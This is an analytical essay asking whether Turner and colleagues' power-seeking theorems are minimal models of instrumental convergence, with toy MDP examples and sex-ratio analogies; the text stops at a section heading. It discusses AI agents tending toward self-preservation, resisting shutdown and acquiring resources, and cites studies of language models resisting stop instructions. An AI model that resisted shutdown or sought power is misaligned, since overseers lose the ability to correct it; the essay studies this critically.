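# Power-seeking theorems as minimal models of instrumental convergence

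## Instrumental convergence and the decision problems used to model it

Instrumental convergence is the thesis that the same few means are useful for a great many different goals. For example, a machine whose only goal is to compute digits of pi and a machine whose only goal is to make paperclips would both get further by staying switched on and acquiring more computing power. The thesis matters to people who study AI risk because, if it is true, they can partly predict how a very capable system would behave without knowing its goals.

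The computer scientist Stephen Omohundro put forward an early version of the instrumental convergence thesis in 2008. In *The Superintelligent Will* (2012), the philosopher Nick Bostrom gave it the wording that later authors usually quote. *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*, by Turner, Smith and colleagues, first appeared in 2019 and formalized part of the thesis. Its theorems, which took their present form in 2021, show that in certain idealized decision problems, most goals make it optimal to stay alive and keep options open.

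### Bostrom's thesis and its two claims

Bostrom distinguishes final goals, which an agent pursues for their own sake, from instrumental goals, which it pursues because they help achieve the final ones. He calls some instrumental values convergent because attaining them would make an agent more likely to achieve its goal, across a wide range of goals and situations. He takes this as "implying that these instrumental values are likely to be pursued" by many intelligent agents.

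Bostrom lists five convergent instrumental goals. The first is self-preservation, because an agent whose goal lies in the future can usually do more to achieve it if the agent still exists then. The second is what Bostrom calls goal-content integrity, since an agent is more likely to work toward its present goal later if it still has that goal. The third is cognitive enhancement, which improves the agent's decisions. The last two are better technology and more resources, which make most construction projects easier. Even a goal as modest as making 32 paperclips may not limit the resources an agent could use, since it could use any surplus to keep recounting the paperclips, as long as recounting doesn't require giving up anything it cares about. Whether an agent has reason to pursue each of the five depends on its situation. A program that can copy itself freely may have little reason to preserve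 any one copy, and an agent with a reliable expert to consult may not need to become smarter.

Omohundro used "drives" to mean "tendencies which will be present unless explicitly counteracted". Bostrom avoids the word because it suggests an inner urge. The instrumental convergence thesis is about reasons for acting that don't require such an urge, as when people file tax returns to avoid the trouble that follows if they don't.

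Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, splits Bostrom's sentence into two claims at the word "implying". Goal Realization is the claim that attaining certain values would make an agent's final goal more likely to be realized, for many goals and in many situations. Goal Pursuit is the claim that a wide range of intelligent agents would be likely to pursue those values. The second claim doesn't follow from the first. Money would help Thorstad with many of his goals, but he wouldn't necessarily rob a bank if he could get away with it, because he also cares about other people, fairness and the rule of law.

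In *Instrumental Divergence*, Gallow draws almost the same distinction for a different reason, which is that getting something useful takes time and can fail. Being a billionaire might help Gallow pursue his ends, but he is not at all likely to try to become one, since the wealth is worth less to him than the time it would take, and he might fail anyway. Likewise, an agent whose only goal is to deliver a quart of milk as soon as possible would do worse if it stopped on the way to the shop to improve its own mind. Gallow blames some of the confusion on the phrase "will be incentivised", which can mean that success would be valuable to the agent or that trying would be rational for it. The first is much easier to show, but only the second bears on what the agent will do.

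Bostrom tries to connect the two claims by arguing that more intelligent agents are more likely to recognize their instrumental reasons. This covers agents that overlook a useful means, but not agents that see the means and judge that its drawbacks outweigh its benefits. People have replied to Gallow that these drawbacks shrink as an agent becomes more capable. But a drawback is just something the agent doesn't want, so assuming that the drawbacks are small means assuming something about the agent's goals, and the thesis was supposed to hold without such knowledge.

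Restatements of the thesis often leave out the inference from a value being useful for many goals to many agents pursuing it. Bostrom writes that many intelligent agents are "likely" to pursue the convergent values, and adds that an agent's behaviour may be hard to predict even when the agent recognizes its convergent reasons. *The Veto Variable* (2026) presents convergence more firmly, as a result about sufficiently capable agents "whatever their terminal goal", though it also reports Gallow's objection.

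### Candy, chocolate or a hug

Goal Realization is fairly easy to believe by reflection alone. Examining Goal Pursuit requires a more exact notion than "a wide range of goals", so the goal is usually drawn at random. *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* (2025) defines a "random agent" roughly as one that maximizes expected utility, with a randomly drawn utility function (which assigns each outcome a number for how good it is). The randomness represents an observer's ignorance about the goal, not randomness in how the agent pursues it. A means counts as convergent if such an agent would more likely than not pursue it. Gallow uses a lower threshold, calling an act convergent in a weak sense if the agent's chance of choosing it from a menu of *n* acts is better than 1/*n*.

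Turner and colleagues use the same device inside a Markov decision process (MDP), the standard model of choice over time in reinforcement learning. Reinforcement learning is the branch of machine learning in which a program learns from numerical rewards. An MDP consists of states, actions, and the probability of each next state given the current state and action. These probabilities do not depend on how the agent reached its current state.

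A small example has five states: start, candy, wait, chocolate and hug. From start, the agent can move to candy or to wait. From wait, it can move to chocolate or to hug. Candy, chocolate and hug are terminal states, which the agent never leaves once it arrives. Every move succeeds with certainty.

A *reward function* R gives the agent a goal by assigning a number to each state, which the agent receives at every step it spends there. A *discount rate* γ (gamma), between 0 and 1, sets how much later rewards count. At γ = 1/2, a reward one step away counts half as much as an immediate one, and a reward two steps away counts a quarter as much. A *policy* is a rule that picks an action in every state. This agent has four policies, because it has two choices at start and two at wait. A policy is *optimal* for a given reward function and discount rate if no other policy beats it.

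Which way should the agent go from start? If it takes the candy it receives R(candy) at every step from then on, a stream worth R(candy)/(1 − γ). If it waits, it receives R(wait) once and afterwards, supposing it chooses well, the larger of R(chocolate) and R(hug) for ever. Multiplying both totals by (1 − γ) leaves a simple comparison. Waiting is optimal when

(1 − γ) · R(wait) + γ · max(R(chocolate), R(hug)) ≥ R(candy).

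Suppose the rewards are 0.7 for candy, 0.1 for wait, 0.9 for chocolate and 0.4 for the hug. At γ = 0.9, the left side is 0.01 + 0.81 = 0.82, which is more than 0.7, so the agent should wait and then take the chocolate. With the same rewards but a less patient agent, at γ = 0.5, the left side is 0.5, so the agent should take the candy. The two options are equally good at γ = 0.75.

Now suppose an observer doesn't know the reward function and draws each state's reward independently and uniformly between 0 and 1. For an agent with γ close to 0, only the next reward matters. Candy and wait are equally likely to have the larger reward, so waiting is optimal for half of reward functions. For an agent with γ close to 1, the reward at wait hardly counts compared with the reward where the agent ends up. Each of the three endings is equally likely to have the highest reward, and the agent can reach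 two of them only by waiting, so waiting is optimal for two thirds of reward functions.

The values in between follow from the inequality. R(candy) is uniform between 0 and 1, so the chance that it falls below any number in that range is that number. The chance that waiting is optimal is therefore the average of the left side. R(wait) averages 1/2 and the larger of two uniform draws averages 2/3, so the left side averages 1/2 + γ/6, which is 65 per cent at γ = 0.9.

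The agent waits under most reward functions only because that path leads to more endings than the other. The reward at wait is drawn the same way as all the others, so the calculation doesn't build in a preference for waiting. If wait led to ten endings instead of two, a very patient agent should wait under ten of every eleven reward functions. If candy represents shutdown, which is irreversible, the toy problem begins to look like a model of self-preservation.

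The toy model also represents Goal Pursuit better than it may seem to. Gallow objected that the billionaire example counts the benefit of having something but leaves out what an agent gives up to get it. An optimal policy already takes that into account, since an agent that waits forgoes the reward from the candy in the meantime, and waiting is still optimal for two thirds of the goals. So in the toy model, it is rational for most agents to keep their options open, and not merely useful to have them.

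The two-thirds figure describes a population of reward functions drawn from a particular distribution. If every reward function in the population rewarded only candy, the fraction would be zero. Any single agent has one reward function, so a patient agent whose best ending is candy takes the candy every time, rather than waiting two times out of three.

### Optimal policies and trained policies

An optimal policy is a mathematical object that exists whether or not anyone finds it or any machine follows it. Once the states, transitions, reward function and discount rate are fixed, there is at least one optimal policy, much as a finite list of numbers has a largest entry.

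In reinforcement learning, a program acts and receives rewards, and an algorithm adjusts the program's parameters so that actions that led to more reward become more likely. After many rounds, training stops, and the rule the program then uses to choose actions is the trained policy. This policy depends on the initial parameters, the situations that came up during training, how the algorithm made its adjustments, and how long training lasted.

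Trained policies can differ from optimal ones even in the candy problem. Suppose a crude learner estimates how much reward follows from each choice at the start, with both estimates initially zero. It tosses a coin for its first choice and afterwards always takes the option with the higher estimate. If the coin sends it to the candy, its estimate for candy rises above zero, its estimate for waiting stays at zero, and it never waits. With the rewards given earlier and γ = 0.9, the optimal policy is to wait, so this learner has an even chance of never finding the optimal policy. Over many random reward functions, it ends up waiting half the time, whatever the discount rate, and so shows no tendency to keep options open. Practical algorithms explore much more, and many get close to the optimum on small problems. Still, working out how often trained policies wait requires analysing the learning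 process, because the figure for optimal policies doesn't determine it.

The gap is harder to close on large problems. Backgammon has about 10²⁰ positions, far too many for a program to visit, and an AI system in ordinary use may encounter an even wider variety of situations. Reward in the MDP also represents the agent's goal, whereas reward in training is a signal for adjusting parameters, and the finished system may not have that reward, or anything else, as its goal.

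The two versions of the pursuit claim also differ in how directly a theorem about optimal policies can support them. Gallow's version is about whether it would be instrumentally rational for an agent to pursue the convergent means, so the theorem can apply directly. Thorstad's Goal Pursuit is about what agents are likely to do. Inferring it from the theorem requires assuming that the agents act nearly optimally, or at least depart from the optimum in ways that preserve the tendency, and that their goals resemble the population of goals used in the theorem.

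Turner and colleagues adopt optimal policies as a reasonable formalization of "highly intelligent agents" and leave extending the theory to learned policies for future work. In their discussion, they concede that their results apply only to optimal policies in finite MDPs, and that even superhuman learned policies are rarely optimal in complex environments. They still expect the key conclusions to generalize, and point out that reinforcement learning researchers aim to push learned policies towards optimality. This conjecture is sensible, but the paper does not prove it.

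Many researchers who cite the theorems are interested in trained systems. In *ShutdownMod*, Biyani, Luyasu and colleagues (2026) list the 2021 paper among prior theory suggesting that agents may resist shutdown, then test how seven language models respond when told to stop. In *Instrumental Choices*, Wiedermann-Möller, Dung and Andriushchenko (2026) cite formal work on power-seeking as a theoretical basis for measuring such behaviour in ten models, though they note that their label describes the type of action and not its cause. In *Power-seeking can be probable and predictive for trained agents* (2023), Krakovna and Kramar start from the results about most reward functions and ask how training affects them, treating the step from optimal to trained agents as a separate problem.

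"May resist" is a modest conclusion, and the power-seeking theorems could well justify it. How much more they can show depends on what kind of model they provide. In philosophy of science, a minimal model is one that deliberately includes only the factors that matter most for a phenomenon. If the theorems are minimal models of instrumental convergence, we need to know which factor they isolate and how far it goes towards making power-seeking likely in an AI system that has actually been trained.

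## What a minimal model is and what it can support

The candy problem has only five states, every move succeeds, and the agent never misjudges anything. Philosophers of science call deliberate distortions and simplifications like these idealizations. People idealize for different reasons, and what counts as a fault in the model depends on the reason.

### Three reasons to idealize

Thirty years of writing on idealization had produced little agreement when Weisberg (2007), in *Three Kinds of Idealization*, tried to organize the subject by distinguishing Galilean, minimalist and multiple-models idealization. Rohwer and Rice (2013), in *Hypothetical Pattern Idealization and Explanatory Models*, describe the aim and justification of each kind.

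In Galilean idealization, a modeller distorts a system because an accurate model is too hard to calculate. Galileo wanted to know how bodies fall when nothing resists them. He had no vacuum, so he studied the system with the least resistance available and assumed that bodies would fall in roughly the same way in a vacuum. This justification is practical and temporary, because the aim is still a complete and accurate description. The modeller should put the missing details back once better mathematics or faster computers allow it.

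Putting omitted details back into a model is called de-idealization. In 1913 Niels Bohr modelled the hydrogen atom with a stationary nucleus and an electron that obeys Newton's mechanics, although electrons in low orbits travel at an appreciable fraction of the speed of light. A few years later Arnold Sommerfeld added relativity. His version predicted the fine structure physicists had observed in hydrogen's spectrum, and it agreed with Bohr's for slow electrons. Luo and Chua (2026), in *De-Idealizing De-Idealization*, conclude that Bohr's results did not essentially depend on ignoring relativity.

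In minimalist idealization, a modeller leaves things out because they make no difference. Weisberg describes it as building models that include "only the core causal factors which gave rise to the phenomenon". A standard example explains Boyle's law, which relates the pressure of a gas to its volume, with a model in which gas molecules never collide. Real molecules do collide, but at low pressure the collisions don't change the prediction. The idealization is justified because the model shows what the phenomenon depends on. Adding the collisions would only obscure this, so there is no reason to expect the idealization to disappear as physics improves.

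Multiple-models idealization means keeping several models that contradict one another. The US National Weather Service uses three because it found that doing so gives the most accurate forecasts. The justification is that a modeller's aims can conflict, as when a more precise model applies to fewer cases. De-idealization isn't the goal here either, since nobody expects a single best model to emerge.

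Some philosophers doubt that de-idealization is a sensible demand on any model. Knuuttila and Morgan point out that scientists rarely begin with a full description of the world that they could return to by reversing their steps. Potochnik argues that scientists put little effort into removing idealizations or even controlling their influence. Luo and Chua concede that scientists can't return to the full description, but they think scientists can still check an idealized model against a somewhat less idealized one, within a stated range of conditions. This seems right, and it applies to minimal models too. The omitted details don't belong in the model permanently, but somebody has to add them back at least once to find out whether they change the result.

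### First drafts and mere possibilities

Calling a model minimal commits the modeller to two claims about its target, the real system the model is supposed to represent. The factors the model includes must operate in the target, and the factors it omits must make little difference to the result. A model can be very simple without supporting either claim.

The same equations can serve as a first draft or as a minimal model. Suppose a physicist leaves friction out of a calculation and someone then shows that friction matters. This refutes the calculation if the physicist offered it as a minimal model, but shows what to add next if it was a first draft.

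Other simple models show only how something could happen. Animals of the same species often fight with restraint, and many biologists once thought that this must have evolved for the good of the group. In 1973 John Maynard Smith and George Price used game theory to show that selection among individuals could produce restraint without selection among groups. In a simple version of their model, the Hawk-Dove game, Hawks escalate a fight until they are injured or the opponent retreats. Doves display, then retreat if the opponent escalates. If winning the resource counts as 2 and an injury as −10, two Hawks average −4 each, since each has an even chance of winning or being hurt. A Hawk gets 2 against a Dove, who gets nothing, and two Doves average 1 each. When a fifth of the population are Hawks, both types average 0.8, so selection favours neither. The other four fifths show restraint, although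 the model includes no selection for the good of the group.

Rohwer and Rice count seven idealizations in this game, including an infinite population and asexual reproduction. They deny that it is a minimal model, because its users were not trying to identify what caused restraint in any actual population. They also doubt that the game isolates natural selection acting on individuals as the real cause, because restraint evolved in such varied populations. On their account, the game removes a puzzle by showing that individual selection is enough in principle to produce restraint.

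One could read the power-seeking theorems modestly, as showing that an agent could have reason to avoid shutdown even if nobody gave it a survival instinct. That would answer a sceptic who thought this impossible. Reading them as minimal models adds the claim that the factor in the mathematics is also important in real systems. That claim needs a different kind of evidence.

### Fisher's argument about sons and daughters

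Most animals produce about as many sons as daughters. This is puzzling in species where a few males father most of the young, since the population could manage with far fewer males. In 1930 the biologist and statistician Ronald Fisher gave an explanation that many biologists still accept.

Suppose a population of 20 males and 80 females produces 400 young. Each has one father and one mother, so males average 400/20 = 20 offspring and females average 400/80 = 5. A mother whose ten children are all sons can therefore expect 200 grandchildren, while one with ten daughters can expect 50. If a tendency to produce sons is heritable, it will spread, and males will become more common. As this happens the advantage of having sons shrinks, and it disappears when the sexes are equally common. With 50 of each, males and females both average 400/50 = 8 offspring, so a mother of ten can expect 80 grandchildren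 whatever her mix of sons and daughters.

Fisher's own conclusion was slightly different, because sons and daughters may take different amounts of resources to raise. Sober's *Sex Ratio Theory, Ancient and Modern* explains that the population settles where parents as a whole invest equally in the two sexes. If *m* males and *f* females survive to independence, and raising each male takes an average of *c*ₘ resources and each female *c*f, then *m* · *c*ₘ = *f* · *c*f. If a daughter takes twice the resources of a son, there will be two sons for every daughter.

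Fisher's sex-ratio model is an optimality model. It identifies which available option does best by some standard, in this case the number of grandchildren, and predicts that the population will end up there. It leaves out how a species determines sex. The power-seeking theorems also concern what is optimal, but in Fisher's case a known process, natural selection, moves populations towards the optimum.

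Fisher isolated the advantage that parents gain from producing the scarcer sex, because its members have more offspring on average.

### Why a model that leaves so much out can explain anything

On Weisberg's view, Fisher's model explains the sex ratio of a deer population because the model and the deer share the decisive factor. The philosopher Michael Strevens holds a similar view and adds that the false assumptions mark the details that make no difference. Mehmet Elgin and Elliott Sober propose testing whether an idealization is harmless by correcting the false assumption and checking whether the predicted value changes much.

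Batterman and Rice (2014), in *Minimal Model Explanations*, argue that a minimal model explains a real system's behaviour because the differences between them can be shown not to matter, rather than because they have features in common. Their main example is the lattice gas automaton, a model of a fluid in which particles move between points on a hexagonal grid. Averaged over many particles, the model's flow through a pipe has the same parabolic profile as a real fluid's, although real molecules aren't confined to a grid. Batterman and Rice say the explanation comes from the renormalization group, a separate mathematical procedure that repeatedly replaces small blocks of a system with their averages, so that irrelevant detail drops out. Systems that end up at the same point under this procedure form a universality class and behave alike on large scales. The lattice gas and real fluids belong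 to one class, so the differences between them cannot affect the flow. The procedure also shows that the flow does depend on interactions being local and on the system obeying certain conservation laws and symmetries.

Lange (2015), in *On “Minimal Model Explanations”*, raises three objections to Batterman and Rice's account. First, if the lattice gas explains how water flows because both belong to the same class, then water should explain the lattice gas equally well, and scientists don't reason that way. Second, membership in the class itself seems to be a common feature, so the account may be no different from the common-features view that Batterman and Rice reject. Third, an explanation by shared features doesn't have to explain why the systems share them. For example, a symmetry can explain how a fluid behaves even if nobody knows where the symmetry comes from.

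McKenna (2021), in *Marc Lange on Minimal Model Explanations*, replies that Batterman and Rice set out to explain a pattern across many different fluids and why a caricature can stand in for them. On this reading, neither water nor the lattice gas explains the other, so the worry about asymmetry doesn't arise. McKenna adds that without the separate argument, the match between the lattice gas and real fluids might be a coincidence.

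Lange seems right that a shared factor can explain a system that someone has already studied. But people who apply a minimal model to AI usually want to say something about systems that nobody has built or tested yet. Such a system may share the factor and still differ from the model in many ways. They therefore need both the shared factor and a reason to think that the differences don't matter, whichever side is right about explanation. Modellers outside physics will rarely have an argument as powerful as the renormalization group, and usually have to make do with changing their assumptions one at a time.

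### When the false parts hold up the true ones

Changing one assumption at a time may not work either, if a model's accurate and inaccurate parts can't be separated. Rice (2019), in *Models Don’t Decompose That Way*, argues that this is the case for many of the best models in science. The view that models explain by sharing decisive factors with the real system depends on three assumptions: the real system divides into relevant and irrelevant features, the model divides into accurate and inaccurate parts, and the accurate parts match the relevant features, so that the inaccurate parts distort only irrelevant ones.

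One of Rice's examples is the ideal gas law, which relates the pressure, volume and temperature of a gas. The theory behind it assumes that molecules take up no space, exert no forces on one another, and have statistically independent velocities. These assumptions let physicists use the standard statistical methods that produce the theory's results. If one simply deletes them, the mathematics no longer applies, so one doesn't get even a slightly less accurate gas law. Rice also describes the Hardy-Weinberg model in genetics, which predicts how common each genetic type will be in an infinite population without selection, mutation or migration. The omitted factors all make a difference in real populations, so the model distorts things that matter.

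If Rice is right about a given model, nobody can defend it by saying that its results come from its accurate part. This could be a serious problem for theorems about optimal policies, since a proof may use exact optimality throughout, in which case no part of it would remain without that assumption.

But a modeller can replace an assumption with a weaker one, instead of deleting it, and derive the result again, as Sommerfeld did for Bohr's atom. If the new derivation works, the result didn't depend on the stronger assumption, however deeply that assumption was built into the original mathematics. Rice allows that some models may decompose, so we can't tell whether the objection applies to a particular model until someone has tried this.

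### Changing the assumptions

Robustness analysis means varying a model's assumptions to find out what a result depends on. The ecologist Richard Levins proposed in 1966 that if models with different assumptions lead to similar results, those results depend relatively little on the details of any one model. Rice objects that applying such results to the world requires, once again, sorting relevant causes from irrelevant ones. More simply, comparing models tests only the assumptions on which they differ. If twenty models all assume perfectly rational agents, their agreement is no evidence about agents that make mistakes.

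In the candy problem, the two-thirds figure depends on treating the endings alike, not on the uniform distribution. For a very patient agent, any continuous distribution of rewards would give the same figure if the observer draws every state's reward independently from it. If candy's reward instead comes from a distribution with much higher values, the fraction falls.

The history of sex-ratio theory shows what a more substantial check can find. In 1871 Charles Darwin gave an earlier argument for equal numbers of males and females, which assumed that animals pair off one to one. If males outnumber females, some males find no partner, so parents with fewer sons have more grandchildren. This works for monogamous species, but if each male has three mates, every female has a partner until females exceed 75 per cent of the population. Selection would then not push a population that is 70 per cent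 female any closer to equality. Darwin withdrew the argument three years later.

In 1884 Carl Düsing dropped the assumption of monogamy by counting average offspring, as in Fisher's argument. The average for males is the number of young divided by the number of males, even if one male fathers a hundred young and most father none. So the argument predicts equal numbers of males and females in polygamous species too. The evidence favours it over Darwin's version. In one group of bark beetles, up to eight females may join a single male, yet about half the young are male. Hamilton (1967), in *Extraordinary Sex Ratios*, knew of only one possible exception in that group and reported evidence that many of the males die without mating.

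### Wasps that mate at home

Hamilton also found that Fisher's argument depended on a tacit assumption that males compete for mates across the whole population. In many small insects and mites, brothers compete mainly with one another. Hamilton imagined a species in which *n* females lay their eggs on the same host, such as a caterpillar. The young mate on that host, and only the mated daughters leave to look for new hosts. Biologists now call the resulting rivalry between males local mate competition.

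Hamilton counted a mother's success as her daughters plus the females that her sons inseminate. Suppose that 30 per cent of every brood is male and that one mother has one more son in place of a daughter. If males compete across a large population, the extra son inseminates an average of 70/30, or about 2.33, females. The mother has one fewer daughter, so Fisher's factor gives her a net gain of about 1.33.

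Now suppose that all mating takes place on the host, between broods of equal size. The mother's sons make up 1/*n* of the males there, so his brothers would otherwise have had 1/*n* of the extra son's matings. There is also one fewer female on the host, and the chance that one of the mother's sons would have inseminated that female was 1/*n*. With two mothers on a host, these losses are about 1.17 and 0.5, and the mother has a net loss of 0.33. With ten mothers, the losses are about 0.23 and 0.1, and she has a net gain of 1.0.

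More generally, if a fraction *x* of each large brood is male, the gain from replacing one daughter with a son is

(1 − 2*x*)/*x* − 1/(*nx*).

The first term is Fisher's factor, which is positive whenever males are in the minority. The second is the loss from local competition. The two balance when *x* = (*n* − 1)/2*n*, which is the ratio Hamilton derived. It gives 25 per cent males for two mothers, 40 per cent for five and 45 per cent for ten, and it approaches Fisher's 50 per cent as the number of mothers grows. For a single mother it gives zero, which in practice means just enough sons to fertilize her daughters. Hamilton described the analysis as approximate. Taylor and Bulmer (1980), in *Local Mate Competition and the Sex Ratio*, later derived the equilibrium more carefully for two systems of inheritance.

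The sex ratios of two related bark beetle species differ as expected. In the species that mates before the females disperse, only 21 of 196 beetles from 18 broods were male. In the other, whose males probably mate with females in newly dug galleries, 26 of 58 young adults were male.

### From a minimal model to a prediction

Fisher's argument is valid, and in large populations with wide competition for mates it predicts well. Someone who applied it to Hamilton's insects would still get the sex ratio badly wrong. Going from a minimal model to a behavioural prediction, a statement of what a particular kind of system will do with all factors included, requires four things:

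1. The modeller can state which factor the model isolates.
2. The result depends on that factor and not on the idealizations.
3. The target system has the factor.
4. There is an estimate of how strongly the other factors in the target act.

Different factors can lead to the same answer in familiar cases, so it is easy to pick the wrong one. Darwin explained the sex ratio by individuals who fail to find a mate, and Fisher explained it by average numbers of offspring. Both explanations predict equal numbers of males and females under monogamy, so a biologist who had studied only monogamous species might not notice that they differ.

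Fisher's model meets the second requirement and Darwin's does not, although both give the wrong ratio once a false assumption is corrected. Darwin's argument needs monogamy to produce the effect, and with three mates per male the push towards equality vanishes over a wide range of ratios. Fisher's assumption of population-wide competition only sets a second factor to zero. When Hamilton added local competition, the term for Fisher's factor stayed the same and another term counted against it. The test is therefore whether the factor's contribution survives when someone corrects the idealization, even if something else now outweighs it, and a result that fails this test was an artefact of the model.

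A proof cannot establish whether the target has the factor, because that is a fact about the world. Sober, in *What Is Evolutionary Theory?*, describes Fisher's model as an if/then statement that might have millions of applications or none. Hamilton describes a case where the factor is missing. In species where males carry a Y chromosome, fathers pass it only to their sons, so a gene on it leaves no copies through daughters. Hamilton calculated what would happen if a mutant Y chromosome caused its carriers to father only sons, starting with one such male in a thousand and with two offspring per female. By the fifteenth generation the expected number of females was below one. As females became scarce, daughters produced many more grandchildren on average than sons did, but this did not slow the spread of the mutant chromosome.

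A tendency claim describes what a factor contributes when it is present and nothing offsets it, so it doesn't require an estimate of the other factors. With 30 per cent males, Fisher's factor is worth 1.33 to a mother who has one more son, whether she shares a host with one other mother or with nine. So one can say that scarcity favours producing males in both populations after checking only the first three requirements. But selection reduces the share of males when two mothers share a host and increases it when ten do, and predicting the direction requires knowing how strong local competition is.

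Tendency claims can still be tested. Sex-ratio models identify causes that make an outcome more likely, as smoking makes cancer more likely. Sober warns against reading them as saying that a given breeding system will always, or even usually, produce a given ratio. The claim about smoking could be true even if most smokers never got cancer. We can test it by checking whether smokers get cancer more often than otherwise similar nonsmokers, and biologists can compare breeding systems in the same way.

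The claim needs care when one factor changes how much another contributes. The two terms in Hamilton's formula add, so it is easy to say how much each contributes. In the candy problem, the extra ending's contribution depends on the discount rate. It adds almost 17 percentage points to the chance that waiting is optimal for a very patient agent, and nothing for one that cares only about the next reward. Anyone making a tendency claim about keeping options open therefore has to specify how patient the agent is.

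## What the 2021 theorems prove

The two-thirds figure for a very patient agent in the candy problem assumes that the observer draws every state's reward independently from the same distribution. The theorems in early versions of the paper by Turner and colleagues needed the same assumption, but the 2021 version dropped it. Its theorems cover every reward function, though only under an unusual definition of "most", and they apply when one choice leaves open a copy of everything that another leaves open.

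### Options as visit distributions

A policy's *visit distribution* lists how much time the agent spends in each state, with a visit *t* steps from now counting as γᵗ of a visit. In the candy problem at γ = 0.9, an agent that goes straight to the candy makes 1 visit to the start state and 0.9 + 0.81 + … = 9 visits to the candy state. An agent that waits and then takes the chocolate makes 1 visit to the start state, 0.9 to the wait state and 8.1 to the chocolate state. Both lists add up to 10, and every policy's list adds up to 1/(1 − γ).

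A policy's value is the number of visits to each state times that state's reward, summed over all states. With the rewards used earlier, the candy is worth 9 × 0.7 = 6.3 and the chocolate 0.9 × 0.1 + 8.1 × 0.9 = 7.38, leaving out the reward at start, which the agent gets either way. Choosing the best policy therefore means choosing the best visit distribution from a finite set. The candy problem has four policies but only three visit distributions from start, because an agent that goes for the candy never uses its rule for what to do at wait.

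These items are an agent's options in the paper's sense. Some never matter. For example, if an agent can stay in either of two states, alternating between them is never strictly better than staying in the one with the higher reward. Turner and colleagues call such an option dominated and can leave it out of their theorems.

The *optimality probability* of an action is the chance that at least one optimal policy takes it, given a distribution over reward functions. The 65 per cent for waiting at γ = 0.9 was an optimality probability. "At least one" means that when two actions tie for best, both count as optimal.

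### How POWER works

Turner and colleagues follow philosophers who define power as the ability to achieve a range of goals. An obvious way to measure this in an MDP is to take the total discounted reward that an optimal agent collects from a state, and average it over many reward functions. This has two defects. The total includes the reward for the state the agent is already in, which it can do nothing about, and it usually grows without limit as γ approaches 1. POWER corrects both:

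POWER(s, γ) = (1 − γ)/γ × the average of [V*(s, γ) − R(s)].

Here V*(s, γ) is the total discounted reward an optimal agent collects starting from state *s*, and the average is over reward functions. Subtracting R(s) removes the reward for the current state. The remaining rewards have weights γ, γ², γ³ and so on, which add up to γ/(1 − γ), so multiplying by (1 − γ)/γ turns the total into a weighted average of future rewards. If all rewards lie between 0 and 1, POWER does too.

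The paper's main example has a central state from which the agent can go left, go right or enter a dead end. On the left are two states, which I will label A and B. The agent can stay at A indefinitely, but from B it can only return to A. On the right are C and D. The agent can stay at either or move between them.

Suppose each state's reward is uniform between 0 and 1. At the dead end the agent has no choice, so POWER is 1/2. At C it can settle in whichever of C and D has the higher reward, so POWER is 2/3, the average of the larger of two uniform draws. These figures don't depend on the discount rate.

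State A falls between them. If A has the higher reward, the agent should stay. If B does, the best it can do is alternate, beginning with B. In both cases its weighted average reward is

(max(R(A), R(B)) + γ · R(A))/(1 + γ),

which averages (2/3 + γ/2)/(1 + γ). At γ = 0.5 this is about 0.61. It approaches 2/3 as γ falls to 0, because an agent that cares only about the next step has as good a choice at A as at C. As γ rises to 1 it falls to 7/12, or about 0.58, since the agent can enjoy B only every other step.

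One action *seeks more POWER* than another if it leads to states with higher POWER on average. In the candy problem, waiting seeks more POWER than taking the candy, because POWER is 2/3 at wait and 1/2 at candy. POWER-seeking is always a comparison between actions, and a policy can gain POWER at one step and give it up at the next.

These rankings, like the two-thirds figure, depend on the distribution of reward functions, so a sceptic could say that the whole result comes from the choice of distribution. The paper's definition of "most" addresses this objection.

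### What "most" means

Permuting a reward function means keeping the same list of rewards but changing which state gets which. The *orbit* of a reward function is the set of all reward functions that permuting it can produce. For example, a reward function that gives 1 to the candy and 0 to every other state has an orbit with five members, one for each state that could receive the 1.

For an agent that maximizes its average reward per step over an unlimited future, only where it ends up matters. If the 1 is on candy, the agent should take the candy. If it is on chocolate or hug, the agent should wait. If it is on start or wait, the choice makes no difference, because the agent leaves those states and never returns. Waiting is therefore better for two members of the orbit, taking the candy is better for one, and neither is better for the other two.

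The definition compares two quantities, such as the optimality probabilities of two actions or the POWER of two states. The first is at least as large as the second "for most" reward functions if every orbit has at least as many members for which the first is strictly larger as members for which it is strictly smaller. Turner and colleagues also permute distributions over reward functions and define "most" for them in the same way. A single reward function is the special case of a distribution that puts all its probability on that function.

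For a reward function with five different rewards, the orbit has 120 members. The candy has the highest reward of the three endings in 40 of them, so waiting is optimal in the other 80. This gives the same two-thirds figure without drawing rewards at random. But treating this share of permutations as the probability that an agent will wait requires a further assumption about how likely each permutation is.

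"Most" is weaker here than in everyday use, because it means "at least as many as not" and so allows a tie. If an agent chooses between two identical doors, going left is optimal for most reward functions, and so is going right.

Each theorem therefore has an extra strictness condition. Roughly, the larger set of options must include something that is uniquely best for some reward function and has no counterpart in the smaller set. The reverse inequality then fails, so the larger set is strictly favored in at least some orbits. It is also strictly favored whenever rewards are independent draws from one continuous distribution (a bounded one, in the case of POWER). There can still be ties in other orbits. For example, a reward function that gives every state the same reward is the only member of its orbit, and it makes every action optimal.

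The theorems also don't establish how large the majority is. Turner and colleagues suspect that it grows as the environment becomes more complex, because there are more ways to match the smaller set with part of the larger one, but they don't prove this.

### Why the larger set never loses

The proof pairs each reward function that favours the smaller set with a permuted one that favours the larger set. If the rewards are 0.9 for candy, 0.4 for chocolate and 0.6 for the hug, a very patient agent should take the candy. Swapping the rewards of candy and chocolate makes the chocolate worth 0.9, so the agent should wait.

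The same thing happens in general. Suppose that a swap of states turns every option in the smaller set into an option in the larger set, and that under some reward function the best option in the smaller set beats everything in the larger one. Swapping the rewards has two effects:

- The larger set is now worth at least as much as the smaller set was before, because it contains counterparts of the smaller set's options, which have taken over their rewards.
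- The smaller set is now worth at most as much as the larger set was before, because its options have taken over the rewards of their counterparts, and those were never worth more than the best option in the larger set.

After the swap, the reward function favours the larger set. Swapping again restores the original rewards, so no two reward functions can share a partner. Each function in the orbit that favours the smaller set therefore has its own partner that favours the larger one, and the functions that favour the smaller set can't be a majority of the orbit.

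The argument doesn't work in reverse. If the hug has the highest reward, swapping the rewards of the candy and the chocolate leaves it the highest, so the agent should wait both before and after the swap. The swap therefore doesn't pair these reward functions with ones that favour the candy. They make up a third of the orbit when all the rewards differ, which is why waiting is optimal for twice as many reward functions as the candy, rather than an equal number.

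This proof uses only the fact that one set of options contains a copy of the other. It doesn't involve survival, resources or intelligence. If the theorems are minimal models, they isolate this containment, and an agent's tendency to avoid shutdown is one consequence of it.

### The conditions of each result

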